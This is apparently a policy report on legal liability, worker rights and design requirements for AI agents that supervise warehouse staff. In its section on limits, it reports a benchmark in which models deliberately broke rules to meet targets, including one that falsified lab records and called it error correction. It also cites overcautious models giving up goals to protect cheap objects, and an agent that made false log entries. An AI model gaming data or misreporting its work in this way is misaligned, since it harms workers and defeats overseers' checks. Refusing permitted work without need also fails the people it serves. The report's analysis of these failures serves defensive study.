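Even after OSHA proves its case, an employer can escape liability by showing "unpreventable employee misconduct". It has to prove that it had a suitable rule, communicated it, looked for violations and enforced the rule when it found them. No court has said what the equivalent evidence for an agent would be, so the table lists possible examples.

| What the employer must have done | Human foreman | AI agent |
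|---|---|---|
| Made a rule | Lockout procedure | Lockout procedure, and a limit on instructions about machines |
| Communicated it | Training | Supplying the rule whenever a task involves a machine |
| Looked for violations | Spot checks | Log searches and staged jams |
| Enforced it | Warnings and dismissal | Restricting or switching off the agent |

Employers who contest OSHA citations often lose because they did not enforce their own safety rules. Deffebach and Kapoor (2021), in *Importance of Supervisor Training and Employee Discipline in Contesting OSHA Citations*, draw that lesson from the case of Angel Brothers, a construction company that OSHA cited for failing to protect a worker from a trench collapse. Discipline normally shows that an employer takes its rules seriously, but a written warning has no effect on software. A court would do better to ask what the employer changed after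 the software's first bad instruction, and how quickly. If the same agent runs 40 warehouses, a near miss at one should count as a warning to the employer about all of them.

An employer could not convincingly blame the injured worker instead. The worker had completed lockout training and reached in anyway, but was following instructions from the agent the employer had put in charge. The Review Commission treats a supervisor's involvement in a violation as strong evidence that the employer enforces its rules poorly, and the same reasoning fits an agent with a supervisor's authority.

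The defence's name also poses a problem, because an agent isn't an employee. If the name is taken literally, an employer can't use the defence for the agent's conduct and would instead have to show that it lacked knowledge, much as it would after a forklift's brakes failed unexpectedly.

### Jobs the law reserves for people

Some safety rules assume that a human will do a particular task. The lockout standard requires an "authorized employee" to inspect each procedure at least once a year, and the inspector can't be the person using it. An agent could schedule the inspection and compare the records, but it isn't an employee, so its own inspection wouldn't comply.

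American construction standards rely heavily on a "competent person" for tasks such as daily trench inspections. This person must be able to identify existing and predictable hazards and have the authority to correct them promptly. Suppose the conveyor is still under construction and the agent supervises the installers. With good cameras and sensors, the agent might spot some hazards sooner than a tired foreman, and the employer could authorise it to stop the work. It might therefore meet both practical requirements, at least for some tasks. But the federal safety act defines a "person" as an individual or an organisation such as a company, which excludes software. An employer that named an agent as its competent person would probably violate the standards, however well the agent performed.

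In Britain, the 1999 management regulations require employers to appoint one or more competent people, with enough training, experience or knowledge for the job, to help them comply with safety law. A company can use an outside consultant, who may use AI, but buying a software licence doesn't count as appointing a person. A report by America's National Safety Council and Wolters Kluwer Enablon similarly recommends using AI as "a tool for decision support, rather than decision authority", according to Safety+Health's *NSC and Wolters Kluwer Enablon explore use of AI in safety*. Enablon sells safety software, so it had some commercial reason to recommend a larger role for AI.

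A good practical reason to keep people in these jobs for now is that a competent person has to notice problems nobody has reported, such as a conveyor motor that smells of burning. But if agents eventually do this better than people, a rule that requires a human could make workplaces less safe unless legislators revise it.

Australian law also places duties on senior people individually. Under the model safety law used in most of Australia, including New South Wales, "officers" must exercise due diligence to make sure the business complies. Officers include directors and others who help make decisions affecting a substantial part of the business. They must understand the hazards of its operations, make sure it has the resources to control those hazards and a way to respond to incidents, and verify that people use both.

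If the conveyor were in Newcastle, a prosecutor could ask the directors whether they knew that an agent was giving instructions about machinery and who read the near-miss reports. A director who received only figures for parcels loaded would struggle to answer. An agent can't take over the director's duty, because only an individual can be a company director in Australia and nobody can transfer a safety duty to someone else. This already applies, whatever happens to the new state provisions on digital work systems. The American safety act is much more lenient toward individuals. Its criminal penalty for breaking a safety standard requires a willful violation that kills an employee, so it wouldn't apply to a lost finger.

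### Can the vendor be liable?

The warehouse probably bought the AI agent from a vendor, which OSHA would find hard to cite. The safety act defines an employer as a business that has employees. OSHA's multi-employer policy covers companies at a shared worksite, but the vendor's staff may never have visited the warehouse. Discrimination law reaches further because, unlike the safety act, it defines an employer to include the employer's agents. In 2024 a federal judge in California relied on that wording to let a job applicant sue Workday, whose software screens candidates for other companies.

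Workers' compensation gives an injured worker more reason to sue the software vendor. Under American systems, an employee hurt on the job normally receives benefits regardless of fault but can't sue the employer for negligence. The employee can still sue other companies, including the maker of a defective product.

Courts have not settled whether an AI agent is a product. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed a product liability claim over a teenager's suicide to proceed against the chatbot company Character.AI, but only for defects in the app's design, not for the ideas it expressed. The parties later settled. Under that ruling's approach, the injured worker would need to blame the agent's design, for instance because it sent instructions about machines without checking whether the power was off. The vendor would reply that the worker is objecting to the agent's words, "pull out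 the box," rather than its design, and that the warehouse connected the agent to a conveyor without giving it the lockout procedure.

European law is clearer because the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers products sold from 9 December 2026, expressly includes software. An injured person has to prove a defect, harm and a causal link, but not negligence, and courts can presume a defect if the producer withholds relevant evidence. The directive applies to the worker's claim against the vendor and doesn't replace the employer's safety duty.

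Britain and Australia also place safety duties on those who design or supply equipment for work. These duties plainly cover the conveyor. They could cover an agent sold as part of its control system, but it is uncertain whether they cover a general-purpose agent that only sends messages.

Contract terms mainly determine who ends up paying. Suppose the agent costs $60,000 a year and the vendor has capped its liability at one year's fees, which is common. If an injury costs the warehouse $200,000, it can recover at most $60,000 from the vendor. The contract may also require the warehouse to reimburse the vendor if the worker sues the vendor, so the warehouse would pay indirectly for a claim the worker couldn't have brought against it. The contract doesn't change the warehouse's duty to the worker or OSHA's power to cite the warehouse.

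Atkinson and Collins (2024), in *Algorithmic Management and a New Generation of Rights at Work*, propose making companies that develop and market algorithmic management tools jointly liable when the tools infringe workers' rights. They point out that workers have no relationship with an outside supplier and no straightforward way to influence a tool's design. The proposal makes sense for the conveyor injury because either the vendor or the warehouse could have prevented it. The vendor is better placed to know how often its agent skips safety steps, while the warehouse knows that reaching under this guard is dangerous. Courts would still need a way to divide the cost, or a vendor with a carefully designed product would pay for injuries caused by a customer who switched off its safeguards.

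### Refusing the instruction

The worker could also have refused. American law protects a refusal only if it is made in good faith, a reasonable person would see a real danger of death or serious injury, and there is too little time to get help from OSHA. Where possible, the worker must also have asked the employer to correct the danger. The Supreme Court upheld this rule in 1980, in a case about two Whirlpool workers who wouldn't step onto a wire screen high above the factory floor. A colleague had fallen through it to his death less than two weeks earlier. The foreman sent the two workers home, and they lost six hours' pay and received written reprimands.

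Reaching into a live conveyor should meet the legal test for danger. If an AI agent orders a worker to do this, and repeats the order when the worker asks it to have the power cut, the worker's request should count as asking the employer, because the employer chose the agent as the worker's contact. No court has confirmed this.

Retaliation is harder to prove when it happens automatically, because nobody at the warehouse decided to punish the worker. Suppose the worker locks out the conveyor first, which takes eight minutes, but the agent has allowed two. Or suppose the worker declines the task and the agent records it as unfinished. Either way, the worker's score drops, and the following week the agent offers the worker two shifts instead of five.

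The employer would say that everyone who leaves a task unfinished loses the same points. This is a serious argument, because in the Whirlpool case the Supreme Court described discrimination as treating someone less favourably than others in a similar position. But a worker who stops to avoid a hand injury isn't in the same position as one who stops for a cigarette, and the right to refuse dangerous work would offer little protection if an employer could penalise both by formula. OSHA generally has to show that the worker would have kept the shifts if not for the protected refusal. Scoring records could prove that more easily than a foreman's memory could. The employer might still deny knowing why the task was unfinished, which again raises the problem of whether it knows what the worker told the agent.

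The filing deadline is a more practical obstacle. The worker has only 30 days to complain to OSHA, and a slow decline in shifts may not be obvious by then, especially if the agent changes everyone's rota weekly. The worker also can't sue directly under the federal safety act. In Europe, workers covered by the Framework Directive have similar protection when they face serious and imminent danger. Australian workers can refuse work over a reasonable concern about a serious and immediate risk, but must tell the business and remain available for other suitable work. Australia's model law also covers contractors, so a courier could use it, while the American rule protects only employees.

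### Whom workers blame

In September 2026 TRADESAFE, a company that sells lockout devices, surveyed 514 American workers in industries such as manufacturing, construction and warehousing. *Does anyone answer for AI errors in safety procedures?* (Tilo, 2026) reports that each respondent read about a faulty safety procedure, which was randomly described as written by a person, drafted by AI and reviewed by a person, or drafted by AI without review.

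| How the employer produced the procedure | Share blaming company leaders or the safety department |
|---|---|
| AI draft, no review | 56% |
| Written by a person | 49% |
| AI draft, reviewed | 39% |

For the unreviewed draft that led to a serious injury, 28% of respondents blamed company leaders, 28% blamed the safety department, and only 9% blamed the employee who handled the document. If the three groups had about 170 people each, the gap between the reviewed and unreviewed drafts is unlikely to be due to chance. The gap between the unreviewed draft and the human-written procedure could easily be due to chance, so the survey is better evidence that people blame a missing review than that they blame the use of AI.

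Only 18% of workers said their workplace had a formal policy on who is accountable for errors in AI-assisted safety documents. Among company leaders, 74% reported that these documents were independently reviewed, but only 23% of safety professionals did. Herbert Post, TRADESAFE's vice president, suggested that leaders may know of checks that others don't see. It seems at least as likely that some leaders assume a review that doesn't happen, since safety professionals would probably be the ones to do it.

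TRADESAFE has an interest in publicising faulty lockout procedures, and public opinion doesn't decide who is legally liable. The survey was also about documents, which someone can review before anyone uses them. Post wants a named person to sign off each procedure. That would work for the warehouse's written lockout rules, but nobody could have signed off the message about the stuck box before the worker read it, unless the agent had to wait for approval.

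## What should an AI agent that directs workers be required to do?

Nobody can approve 400 messages a day before workers read them, so most of an AI supervisor's orders will go out unchecked. The employer has to decide beforehand what the agent may order and how it must respond when something goes wrong. Some requirements below follow from employers' existing duties. Others respond to failures in Andon Labs' businesses or Amazon's warehouses, and no law imposes them yet.

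### Nine requirements

Where the last column says "law", the duty falls on the employer or developer, often under a rule that doesn't mention AI.

| The agent must... | Duty or failure behind it | Test | Main difficulty | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep to assessed tasks and methods | Risk assessment; Mona's eggs | It refers an unlisted method to a person | No list covers everything a shift needs | Assessment is law in Europe and Britain; the list is a proposal |
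| Obey limits on pace, hours and heat | EU working-time rules; California's heat rules; Amazon's rates | No backlog makes it exceed a limit | Choosing the right number for pace | Law for hours in the EU and heat in California; a numerical pace limit is a proposal |
| Protect breaks | EU working-time rules; quota laws | It sends no tasks during a break and lowers the target to allow for it | Scans record a toilet trip as idle time | Law in the EU, and for large warehouses in at least five US states |
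| Accept refusals and stop-work calls | Right to refuse dangerous work | A safety refusal leaves score, pay and shifts unchanged | Telling a safety refusal from an ordinary one | Law for serious danger; a proposal for lesser risks |
| Pass reported hazards to a named person | Luna's unanswered emails | A report reaches someone within five minutes on any shift | Trivial reports can bury urgent ones | Proposal |
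| Admit what it can't see | Mona's made-up street sketch | With the camera off, it asks the worker before ordering a lift | Models can fill gaps with guesses | Proposal |
| Say that it is an AI | Luna's job interviews | It says so in its first message, without being asked | People may respond less well to its feedback | Law in the EU since August 2026; mostly a proposal elsewhere |
| Check training and equipment | Training duties, such as those for forklift drivers | It won't assign a forklift to someone whose certificate has expired | Records go out of date | Training is law; the automatic check is a proposal |
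| Keep records | Vendo's false entries | It can't edit the log of its orders and the data behind them | Detailed logs also track workers | Law for high-risk AI in the EU from December 2027; otherwise mostly a proposal |

A list of approved methods is hard to write well, but a list of banned ones would miss dangers the employer hadn't foreseen. Few café owners, for example, would have thought to ban cooking whole eggs in a high-speed oven. With a list of approved methods, the agent has to refer anything not on it to a person, which is safer but slower. Tasks like dusting shelves don't need this check, so the list could cover only work with machines, chemicals, heights, heat or heavy loads. The agent would still have to recognise which orders involve such work. The list also has to cover combinations, since bleach and descaler are each fairly safe alone but dangerous when mixed.

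Employers may worry that workers will use stop-work calls to avoid work. If each of 300 workers makes one unnecessary call a month and loses five minutes, the employer loses 25 working hours out of about 48,000, or 0.05%. A manager can talk to someone who makes ten such calls a week, but the agent shouldn't investigate or score the calls, because workers who expect an argument will stop making them.

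An agent that can't see the workplace should tell workers so, but it should also ask about conditions there, such as how heavy a box is and whether the aisle is clear, and wait for an answer. These questions are more useful than repeating the warning at the end of every message, because workers will soon ignore it.

### Why limits should be constraints

A designer can discourage an agent from exceeding a safe pace by deducting points, or can prevent it from ordering a faster pace. Suppose the agent earns 2 points for every unit a worker handles and loses 1 point for every unit above a safe limit of 200 an hour. It would still gain a net 1 point for each unit above the limit.

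| Units per hour | Credit | Charge | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 400 | 0 | 400 |
| 250 | 500 | 50 | 450 |
| 300 | 600 | 100 | 500 |

Each unit above the limit still earns a net point, so the agent does best by pushing the worker as fast as possible. A charge of 3 points would fix this, because each extra unit would then lose a point. But the charge must always exceed the reward. If the sales department adds 2 points per unit for same-day orders, an extra unit gains a point again, although nobody changed the safety setting. The same problem arises if the system records only half the excess units, since the average charge drops from 3 points to 1.5.

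With a hard cap, the software rejects any target above 200, so the agent can score at most 400, whatever the reward. The agent maximises output within the limit, instead of maximising output minus a penalty.

The agent should have to stay within a fixed cap, rather than lose points for exceeding it. Economists often prefer charges to caps, for example in controlling pollution, because a charge allows an occasional excess when it is worth a lot. But a charge works best when it reflects the harm, and nobody can put a reliable price on one more lift by a tired worker. Taking points from the agent also leaves the worker to suffer the injury. The British and Australian duties let employers weigh risk against cost, but people can do that when they choose the cap, and the agent shouldn't repeat the calculation every time a lorry is late.

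A limit written only in the agent's instructions is a weak constraint. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 language models in 40 scenarios where a performance target conflicted with stated rules. Five of the scenarios concerned logistics or industry. The share of runs in which a model deliberately broke the rules ranged from 0% (Claude Opus 4.7) to 62.8% (Grok 4.20), and it was at least 25% for nine of the 12 models.

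In one scenario, an agent had to invite 50 eligible patients to a clinical trial but found only 30. One model overwrote the laboratory results of the other 25 and said it was correcting data errors. It changed only the records that the eligibility check relied on, not the check itself. A warehouse agent that can edit item weights could get around a limit on kilograms per hour in the same way, so separate software should enforce the limit, using data the agent can't change.

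Phrasing the target more gently doesn't solve the problem. In versions of the scenarios that stated the target without ordering the agent to reach it, Grok 4.20 still broke the rules in 56.4% of runs, compared with 69.2% under a direct order. These percentages don't predict how often agents would misbehave in a real warehouse, because Li and colleagues deliberately built loopholes into the scenarios. Newer models have also replaced most of those they tested. The perfect score is limited reassurance, since 40 scenarios without a failure are statistically compatible with failures in up to 8.8% of similar ones.

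Agents can also be too cautious. *ManagerBench* (Simhi, Herzig and colleagues, 2025) made models choose between an option that met a business goal but harmed people and a safe option that performed worse. In one example, a farm could raise its efficiency but would cause minor injuries to its workers. In a control set, the option that met the goal damaged only cheap, replaceable objects.

| Model | Chose not to harm people | Accepted damage to cheap objects |
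|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 44% | 97% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 56% | 85% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning effort | 87% | 44% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 96% | 13% |

Claude Sonnet 4 usually protected people, but it also gave up most of its business goals to protect furniture. An employer would soon bypass a supervisor that did this. The models are from 2025, and a real manager could often find a third option, so the exact scores matter less than the pattern. Simhi and colleagues also found that the models rated harm much as people did, which suggests that they identified the danger but gave it the wrong priority. Adding a sentence that stressed the goal cut some models' harm-avoidance scores by more than ten points.

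A hard cap helps with both problems. The agent can't risk injuring a worker's back to increase output, and as long as it stays below the cap, it can pursue output without stopping for every small risk.

### What a cap misses

An employer that caps the hourly picking rate also needs limits on weight and on the shift total. Suppose a warehouse caps picking at 240 items an hour. If the average item weighs 1 kg, a picker moves up to 240 kg an hour. If a promotion on pet food raises the average to 3 kg, the picker can move 720 kg an hour without the agent breaking any rule. The cap also doesn't account for fatigue over a whole shift. A picker who works at the cap for nine hours handles 2,160 items, well above the limit of 1,940 that Amazon's Elderwand project estimated.

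A cap on pace can make the work faster. If pickers averaged 200 items an hour before the employer set a cap of 240, an agent told to maximise output will move everyone towards 240, a 20% increase. The employer could prevent this by also setting a lower cap on the weekly average, so that the agent can set a pace of 240 only for short peaks.

Workers also differ in what they can safely do. NIOSH designed its lifting equation to protect nearly all healthy workers, which leaves out someone who is pregnant or has a bad shoulder. Willamina Barclay, a pregnant picker at an Amazon warehouse in Rochester, New York, felt lightheaded and asked for a seat. According to a lawsuit described in Labor Notes' *‘Delay, Deny, Discipline’ Is Amazon’s Real Pregnancy Policy, Workers Say* (2026), a manager refused because she had no formal accommodation, and said that if he gave her a chair he would have to give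 everybody one. Barclay had already asked several times for a seat, extra breaks and to be excused from ladders and heavy lifting. If the account is right, a human manager applied a uniform rule rigidly, and an AI agent with the same cap for every worker would do so in every warehouse it ran.

The cap may also be wrong. An agent could enforce a bad cap for months and miss signs that a foreman might notice, such as half the shift rubbing their wrists. The best safeguard is probably to let the agent lower the cap but never raise it. If stop-work calls or reports of pain increase at one station, the agent could cut the pace there by a fifth and ask a person to check the work. Only a person should be able to restore the old pace, after that check.

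### When instructions conflict

The most common conflict will be between a safety limit and a production target. Suppose an agent has 12 pickers, two hours and 6,500 items to send. If the safety cap is 240 items an hour for each picker, they can manage 5,760. The agent should tell a manager straight away that about 740 items will miss the lorry, and ask whether to bring in more staff or send those items later. If it waits until the last half hour, the manager will have no good options and may be tempted to switch off the cap.

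Employers can create this conflict without noticing. If an employer tells an agent to reduce injuries without hurting productivity, as Amazon told its Soteria team, the agent would have to rule out slower work without considering it.

When instructions conflict, OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how the company's models should behave, ranks the company's rules above those of the business using the model, and the business's above those of the individual user. In a warehouse, the employer is the business and the picker is at most a user, so by default the employer's target outranks a picker's request to slow down. The employer therefore has to include the worker's right to slow down or stop in its own instructions, and preferably also build it into software outside the model.

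In an emergency, such as a pallet trapping a worker's leg, an agent that refuses to discuss anything off its approved list is useless, but if it invents a lifting method, it could injure a second person. The employer should therefore write the agent's emergency actions in advance: stop work in the area, call the emergency services and the named manager, and tell people where to find the first-aid kit. The agent should never order anyone into danger or tell anyone to stay. In an evacuation, it should repeat a route that a person has checked, since people have followed a robot through smoke even after watching it get lost.

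Some workers will want to exceed the limit to earn more. Suppose a picker earns 10 cents for every item above 200 an hour. At 280 items the bonus is $8 an hour, and a cap of 240 would halve it. A strong, experienced picker has a fair complaint, particularly after years without an injury. But the agent can't let people exceed the limit on request, because those who most need the money will ask however sore they are. Fast pickers also raise the standard for everyone else where the employer ranks workers against each other. The employer can't transfer its safety duty to pickers by getting their consent, but it could make up the lost $4 through higher hourly pay, or reward accuracy instead of speed.

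Adapting work to a person may require health information that privacy law restricts. European data-protection law gives health data special protection but allows employers to use it where employment law makes this necessary. The agent rarely needs the diagnosis, so an occupational health nurse could record only the worker's limits, such as "needs a seat, no ladders, nothing over 5 kg", and keep the reason in a separate file. Colleagues or the agent might still guess the diagnosis, so the employer should also prevent the agent from using the limits for anything other than adapting the work, such as deciding who gets extra shifts.

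Sometimes the employer can avoid collecting the information. If every station has a chair, nobody has to disclose a pregnancy to sit down. A button could likewise let any picker lower the pace for an hour without giving a reason.

Letting software infer how workers feel is riskier. California's AB 1883, signed with SB 947, bans AI surveillance tools that infer employees' emotional state. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 and exempts tools used for safety, according to an employers' guide cited in SmarterArticles' *No Robo Bosses Act* (2026). An employer could try to call almost any monitoring a safety tool. A reasonable test is whether the tool's output can only be used to reduce a worker's load. If a camera's estimate of tiredness also reaches the person who decides on dismissals, workers will have good reason to hide their tiredness.

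### Does human review catch bad decisions?

SB 947, the Platform Work Directive and the AI Act all rely on people to catch mistakes made by software. Research on automation gives two reasons to doubt that this will work. Automation complacency is the tendency to monitor a system less closely because it usually works. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a system's advice even when other evidence contradicts it. In a 2010 review, Parasuraman and Manzey found that complacency affects experts as well as beginners, and that it arises when people have several tasks competing for their attention; shift managers nearly always do.

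*Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), from the EU's data-protection supervisor (EDPS), describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists assessed 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from AI. The most experienced group was right about 82% of the time when the suggestion was correct, but only about 46% of the time when it was wrong. These specialists could look directly at the evidence, whereas a manager reviewing a picker's target on a screen may have only the data the software used.

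Explanations don't necessarily help reviewers. In another experiment EDPS cites, 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for fictional patients, and were less accurate when given wrong recommendations with easily understood explanations. An agent can produce a fluent reason for any target, so requiring it to give reasons could make reviewers less careful.

Other studies find that people often ignore the software. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues asked 1,411 personnel and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to choose between pairs of applicants. One group had no AI, a second had advice from a model that ignored gender and nationality, and a third had advice from a model that used both and favoured men and Germans. Even when the AI rated one applicant well ahead, participants chose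 that applicant only about 55% of the time. They followed the discriminatory model as readily as the fair one, so their willingness to go against the AI's advice didn't remove the bias.

*Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on judges, reports a trial in which judges followed a risk tool's recommendations 70% of the time. *BiasLab* (2026) cites an experiment in which people chose the candidates favoured by a racially biased AI up to 90% of the time. How often people agree with software varies widely, and does little by itself to show whether they catch its errors. A reviewer who rejected 30% of an agent's orders at random would miss most of the dangerous ones while appearing diligent.

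Reviewers also need a reason to care about the people affected. In follow-up interviews, the professionals in the Italian and German study said they put their company's interests above their own view of fairness. A warehouse manager whose bonus depends on throughput has a similar conflict when a picker asks for a slower pace. Fortune (2022) quotes a former Amazon employee who said managers joked during a labour shortage that it didn't matter what workers got written up for, because the personnel department would excuse it. If the managers were right, the outcome of a review depended partly on how badly Amazon needed staff.

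### Supervisors who disagree with the software

In some workplaces, supervisors have the authority to override software but are under pressure not to use it. Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026) interviewed 16 American workers for *From Tool to Agent*, five of whom used systems that directed work or made recommendations that had become the default. One, a recruiting director, said that departing from the recommendation "feels like the decision that needs defending". A restaurant worker described weekly visits from someone who checked whether staff were following the schedule. Five interviews can't show how common this pressure is, but it is plausible, because managers can blame the system if they follow a bad target but have to explain the late parcels themselves if they slow the line.

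Poland's employment service tried a similar arrangement between 2014 and 2019. Software sorted jobseekers into three groups that determined how much help they got, and advisers could change the classification. EDPS reports that the advisers had heavy workloads, little training and no clear guidance on when to intervene, and that some local managers discouraged or forbade changes. The Polish foundation Panoptykon found that advisers changed fewer than 1% of the classifications.

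Business Insider reported in July 2026 that some Amazon warehouse managers were bypassing software that decides where staff should work. According to Shopifreaks' *Amazon warehouse managers don’t like an algorithm dictating their jobs*, one manager asked on Slack whether the software understood the difference between a colleague who was six foot three and weighed 250 pounds and a 67-year-old who weighed under 100 pounds. The manager was talking about who would do the job better, but size and age also matter when deciding who should lift what.

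Amazon's planning documents described overrides as a problem and included the line "Hard enforcement is the end goal for 2026." The company said that the story's premise was wrong, that it was testing the software at a few American sites, that managers remained in charge of staffing, and that the quotes came from an early document.

Amazon had some grounds for frustration. The Chinese technology site IT之家 adds that the documents included complaints about managers who overstaffed their areas and edited records to hide working hours, and the argument that Amazon couldn't measure the algorithm's accuracy unless people followed it. BGR's *Amazon's AI Warehouses Are Struggling With A Real Human Problem* reports that managers mainly feared having too few people to keep up their area's productivity. So these overrides weren't necessarily about safety, although an extra worker also reduces everyone's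 load.

Hard enforcement would solve the measurement problem, but it would also remove managers' ability to check the software. Amazon could instead ask managers to choose a reason for each override, then compare injuries and output on similar shifts with and without overrides. Overrides made for safety should always take effect immediately. Cheon and Erickson found that managers in Amazon's warehouses still exercised some judgement alongside the tracking system. An employer that removes this discretion will need another way to learn what the software missed.

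Speed makes meaningful review harder still. One of the Amazon tools rechecks staffing about every three minutes, according to Shopifreaks' *Amazon is testing software that automatically reshuffles warehouse workers in real time* (2026). That is about 200 checks in a ten-hour shift. If each check proposed two moves and the manager spent a minute on each move, the reviews would take almost seven hours. In practice the manager would start approving moves without reviewing them. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) calls this approval fatigue, and *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that it can set in unnoticed long before anything visibly fails.

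A reviewer who can't realistically catch errors may still be blamed for them. According to SmarterArticles, the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs a crash. Lee and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Özdemir and colleagues that found frontline supervisors answering for algorithmic decisions they could neither fully understand nor contest. Naming a responsible manager helps only if the employer also gives that manager the means to do the job.

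### Conditions for useful review

The EDPS adopts four conditions for human oversight from Sterz and colleagues (2024). The reviewer needs a way to intervene, access to relevant information, the freedom to override the system, and intentions that fit the role. In a warehouse, the reviewer needs a control that changes the target immediately and information beyond the scan data, such as the worker's account or a look at the station. Overrides mustn't count against the manager's productivity score. For decisions about pace, the reviewer should preferably report to the safety department.

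Reviewers must also have enough time to check the agent's messages. Reviewing 400 messages a day at three minutes each would take 20 hours. If 15 of them concern machines, chemicals or heavy loads, reviewing only those takes 45 minutes. The agent would hold these 15 until someone approved them and send the rest immediately, within its caps. Separate software should sort the messages, because an agent that overlooks a hazard will also fail to flag it.

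An agent's overall accuracy is a poor guide to how much review it needs. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports a comparison of two systems whose unaided accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach a reliability target of 76%, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's. The paper also cites a survey of 86 AI agent systems in use, 68% of which ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened. An agent that supervises a whole shift would run for far more steps.

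Reviewers also do better if they form their own view before seeing the recommendation. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends this. It also recommends requiring reviewers to give a written reason whether they agree or disagree. For example, a manager could look at the orders and available staff and write down a safe pace for the next hour before seeing the agent's figure. This is too slow to do for every target but feasible for changes to a cap.

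An employer can test whether managers review an AI agent's proposals before approving them by adding some deliberately bad proposals to the queue and blocking them from reaching workers, so that nobody is put at risk. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) proposes this for banks, along with measuring how long people take to approve proposals and how often they reject them. A manager who takes four seconds to approve an order to clear a jammed machine with the power on is probably not reviewing proposals properly.

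Even good reviewers miss some dangerous messages. If one message in 500 is dangerous, the agent sends 400 a day and reviewers catch 70% of the dangerous ones, about one dangerous message would reach a worker every four days. For hazards the employer can specify in advance, such as excessive weight or an unlocked machine, a hard limit is much better.

### What published guidance covers

Safety institutes have begun to address the pace of work set by software, but only in general terms. The Canadian Institute for Work & Health's *How to make AI healthier and safer for workers*, published in September 2026, recommends measures for employers at seven points in an AI system's life, including matching the pace of work to human capabilities, assessing how the system could increase injuries, and designing it with the workers affected. The institute calls the framework preliminary and doesn't suggest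 a specific pace.

EU-OSHA similarly recommends human control, transparency, training and consultation with workers. Some employers may not realise the guidance applies to them. In EU-OSHA surveys, 13% of European firms said in 2019 that they used digital systems to determine the pace of work, while 52% of workers said in 2022 that digital technology determined their speed. The questions and years differ, but a gap that wide may mean that many managers don't think of a scanner or a ticket queue as setting a pace.

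A company could also follow the main international standards without setting a maximum pace of work or deciding what its agent may tell a worker to do. ISO 45001, the standard for safety management systems, requires organisations to look for hazards in workload and working hours, reassess risks when work changes, and protect workers who leave a dangerous situation. ISO 45003 lists machine pacing among psychosocial hazards. ISO/IEC 42001, on managing AI, requires an assessment of how a system could affect people. All three are voluntary unless a contract or law requires them.

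AI developers' usage policies focus on hiring and firing. OpenAI's October 2025 policies forbid automating high-stakes employment decisions without human review. Anthropic's policy, revised in September 2025, calls for review by a qualified professional when its models help make employment decisions, but only in consumer products. An instruction to unjam a conveyor has high stakes for the worker who carries it out, but neither policy clearly treats it as an employment decision.

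Anthropic's published principles for Claude, from January 2026, come closer to some of the nine requirements. Regardless of the instructions a business gives it, Claude should provide basic safety information when someone's life is at risk and shouldn't deny being an AI to anyone who sincerely asks. Luna, which runs on Claude, could follow the second rule and still interview a job applicant without saying it is an AI, as long as the applicant didn't ask. An employer that wants applicants and workers to know from the start has to instruct the agent to tell them.

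## How could compliance be audited?

An audit of an AI supervisor should establish whether the employer has set safe limits on what the agent may order, and whether the agent keeps to them in day-to-day work. No law appears to require such an audit yet. But auditors already check injury logs, safety management systems and hiring software, and some of those audits have gone wrong in ways that an audit of an AI supervisor could avoid.

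### Four kinds of evidence

Documents show what the employer decided and when. A dated risk assessment can prove that someone set a limit of 240 picks an hour before the agent started work, and a change log can prove who later raised it to 260. But a language model can write a plausible risk assessment in a minute, and even a careful assessment may describe software that has since changed. The auditor should ask for the measurements used to set the limit, and check whether the employer repeated the assessment after changing the model, its instructions or the floor layout.

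Operating records cover the agent's instructions and targets, managers' overrides, breaks, refusals and what happened to workers afterwards. They are the best evidence of whether the agent obeyed a limit, but averages can hide a breach. A picker who handles 300 items an hour for four hours and 160 for the next four averages 230, which is below a cap of 240 an hour. The records also leave out what happens away from the software, such as a team leader shouting at people to hurry. Vendo recorded purchases it hadn't made, so an auditor shouldn't rely on entries that only the agent has written.

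Scenario tests put the agent in a staged situation, such as a jammed conveyor, before the employer starts using it and again after each model update. One order to reach into a live machine is enough to show that the agent can give such an order, but even a long run of safe answers can't rule out that it will.

Outcome data, such as injury records, near-miss reports and worker surveys, are the only direct evidence of whether people get hurt, but they arrive late and are hard to interpret. Near-miss reports may rise because the workplace has become more dangerous or because workers trust the reporting system more. Surveys can reveal pain that was never recorded in the injury log, though workers who fear for their jobs may say they feel fine.

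### Why a good injury record can mislead

Suppose a warehouse with 200 full-time workers has an underlying rate of 6 injuries per 100 workers a year, so it expects 12. In the first year under an AI supervisor it records 8, and the manager announces that injuries have fallen by a third. If injuries occur independently, their number roughly follows a Poisson distribution, in which the probability of exactly k injuries is:

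P(k) = e⁻¹² × 12ᵏ ÷ k!

The probabilities for zero to eight injuries add up to 15.5%, so the warehouse would record eight or fewer in about one year in six even if nothing had changed. The count would have to be six or fewer for the probability to fall below 5%.

A deterioration is just as easy to miss. If the agent made the work a third more dangerous, the expected number of injuries at the warehouse would rise from 12 to 16 a year. To keep false alarms below 5%, an auditor could raise an alarm only at 19 or more injuries, and the more dangerous warehouse would reach 19 in only about a quarter of years. Pooling sites helps a lot. Across ten warehouses at the original injury rate, the expected total is 120 a year, and chance alone would produce 80 or fewer less than once in a thousand years.

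All of this assumes the log is complete. *Workplace Safety and Health* (2024), by the US Congress's audit office, GAO, surveyed 62 warehouse workers, who described 78 work-related injuries or illnesses over two years. They had not told their employers about 21 of these (27%). Delivery workers had not told theirs about 214 of 594 (36%).

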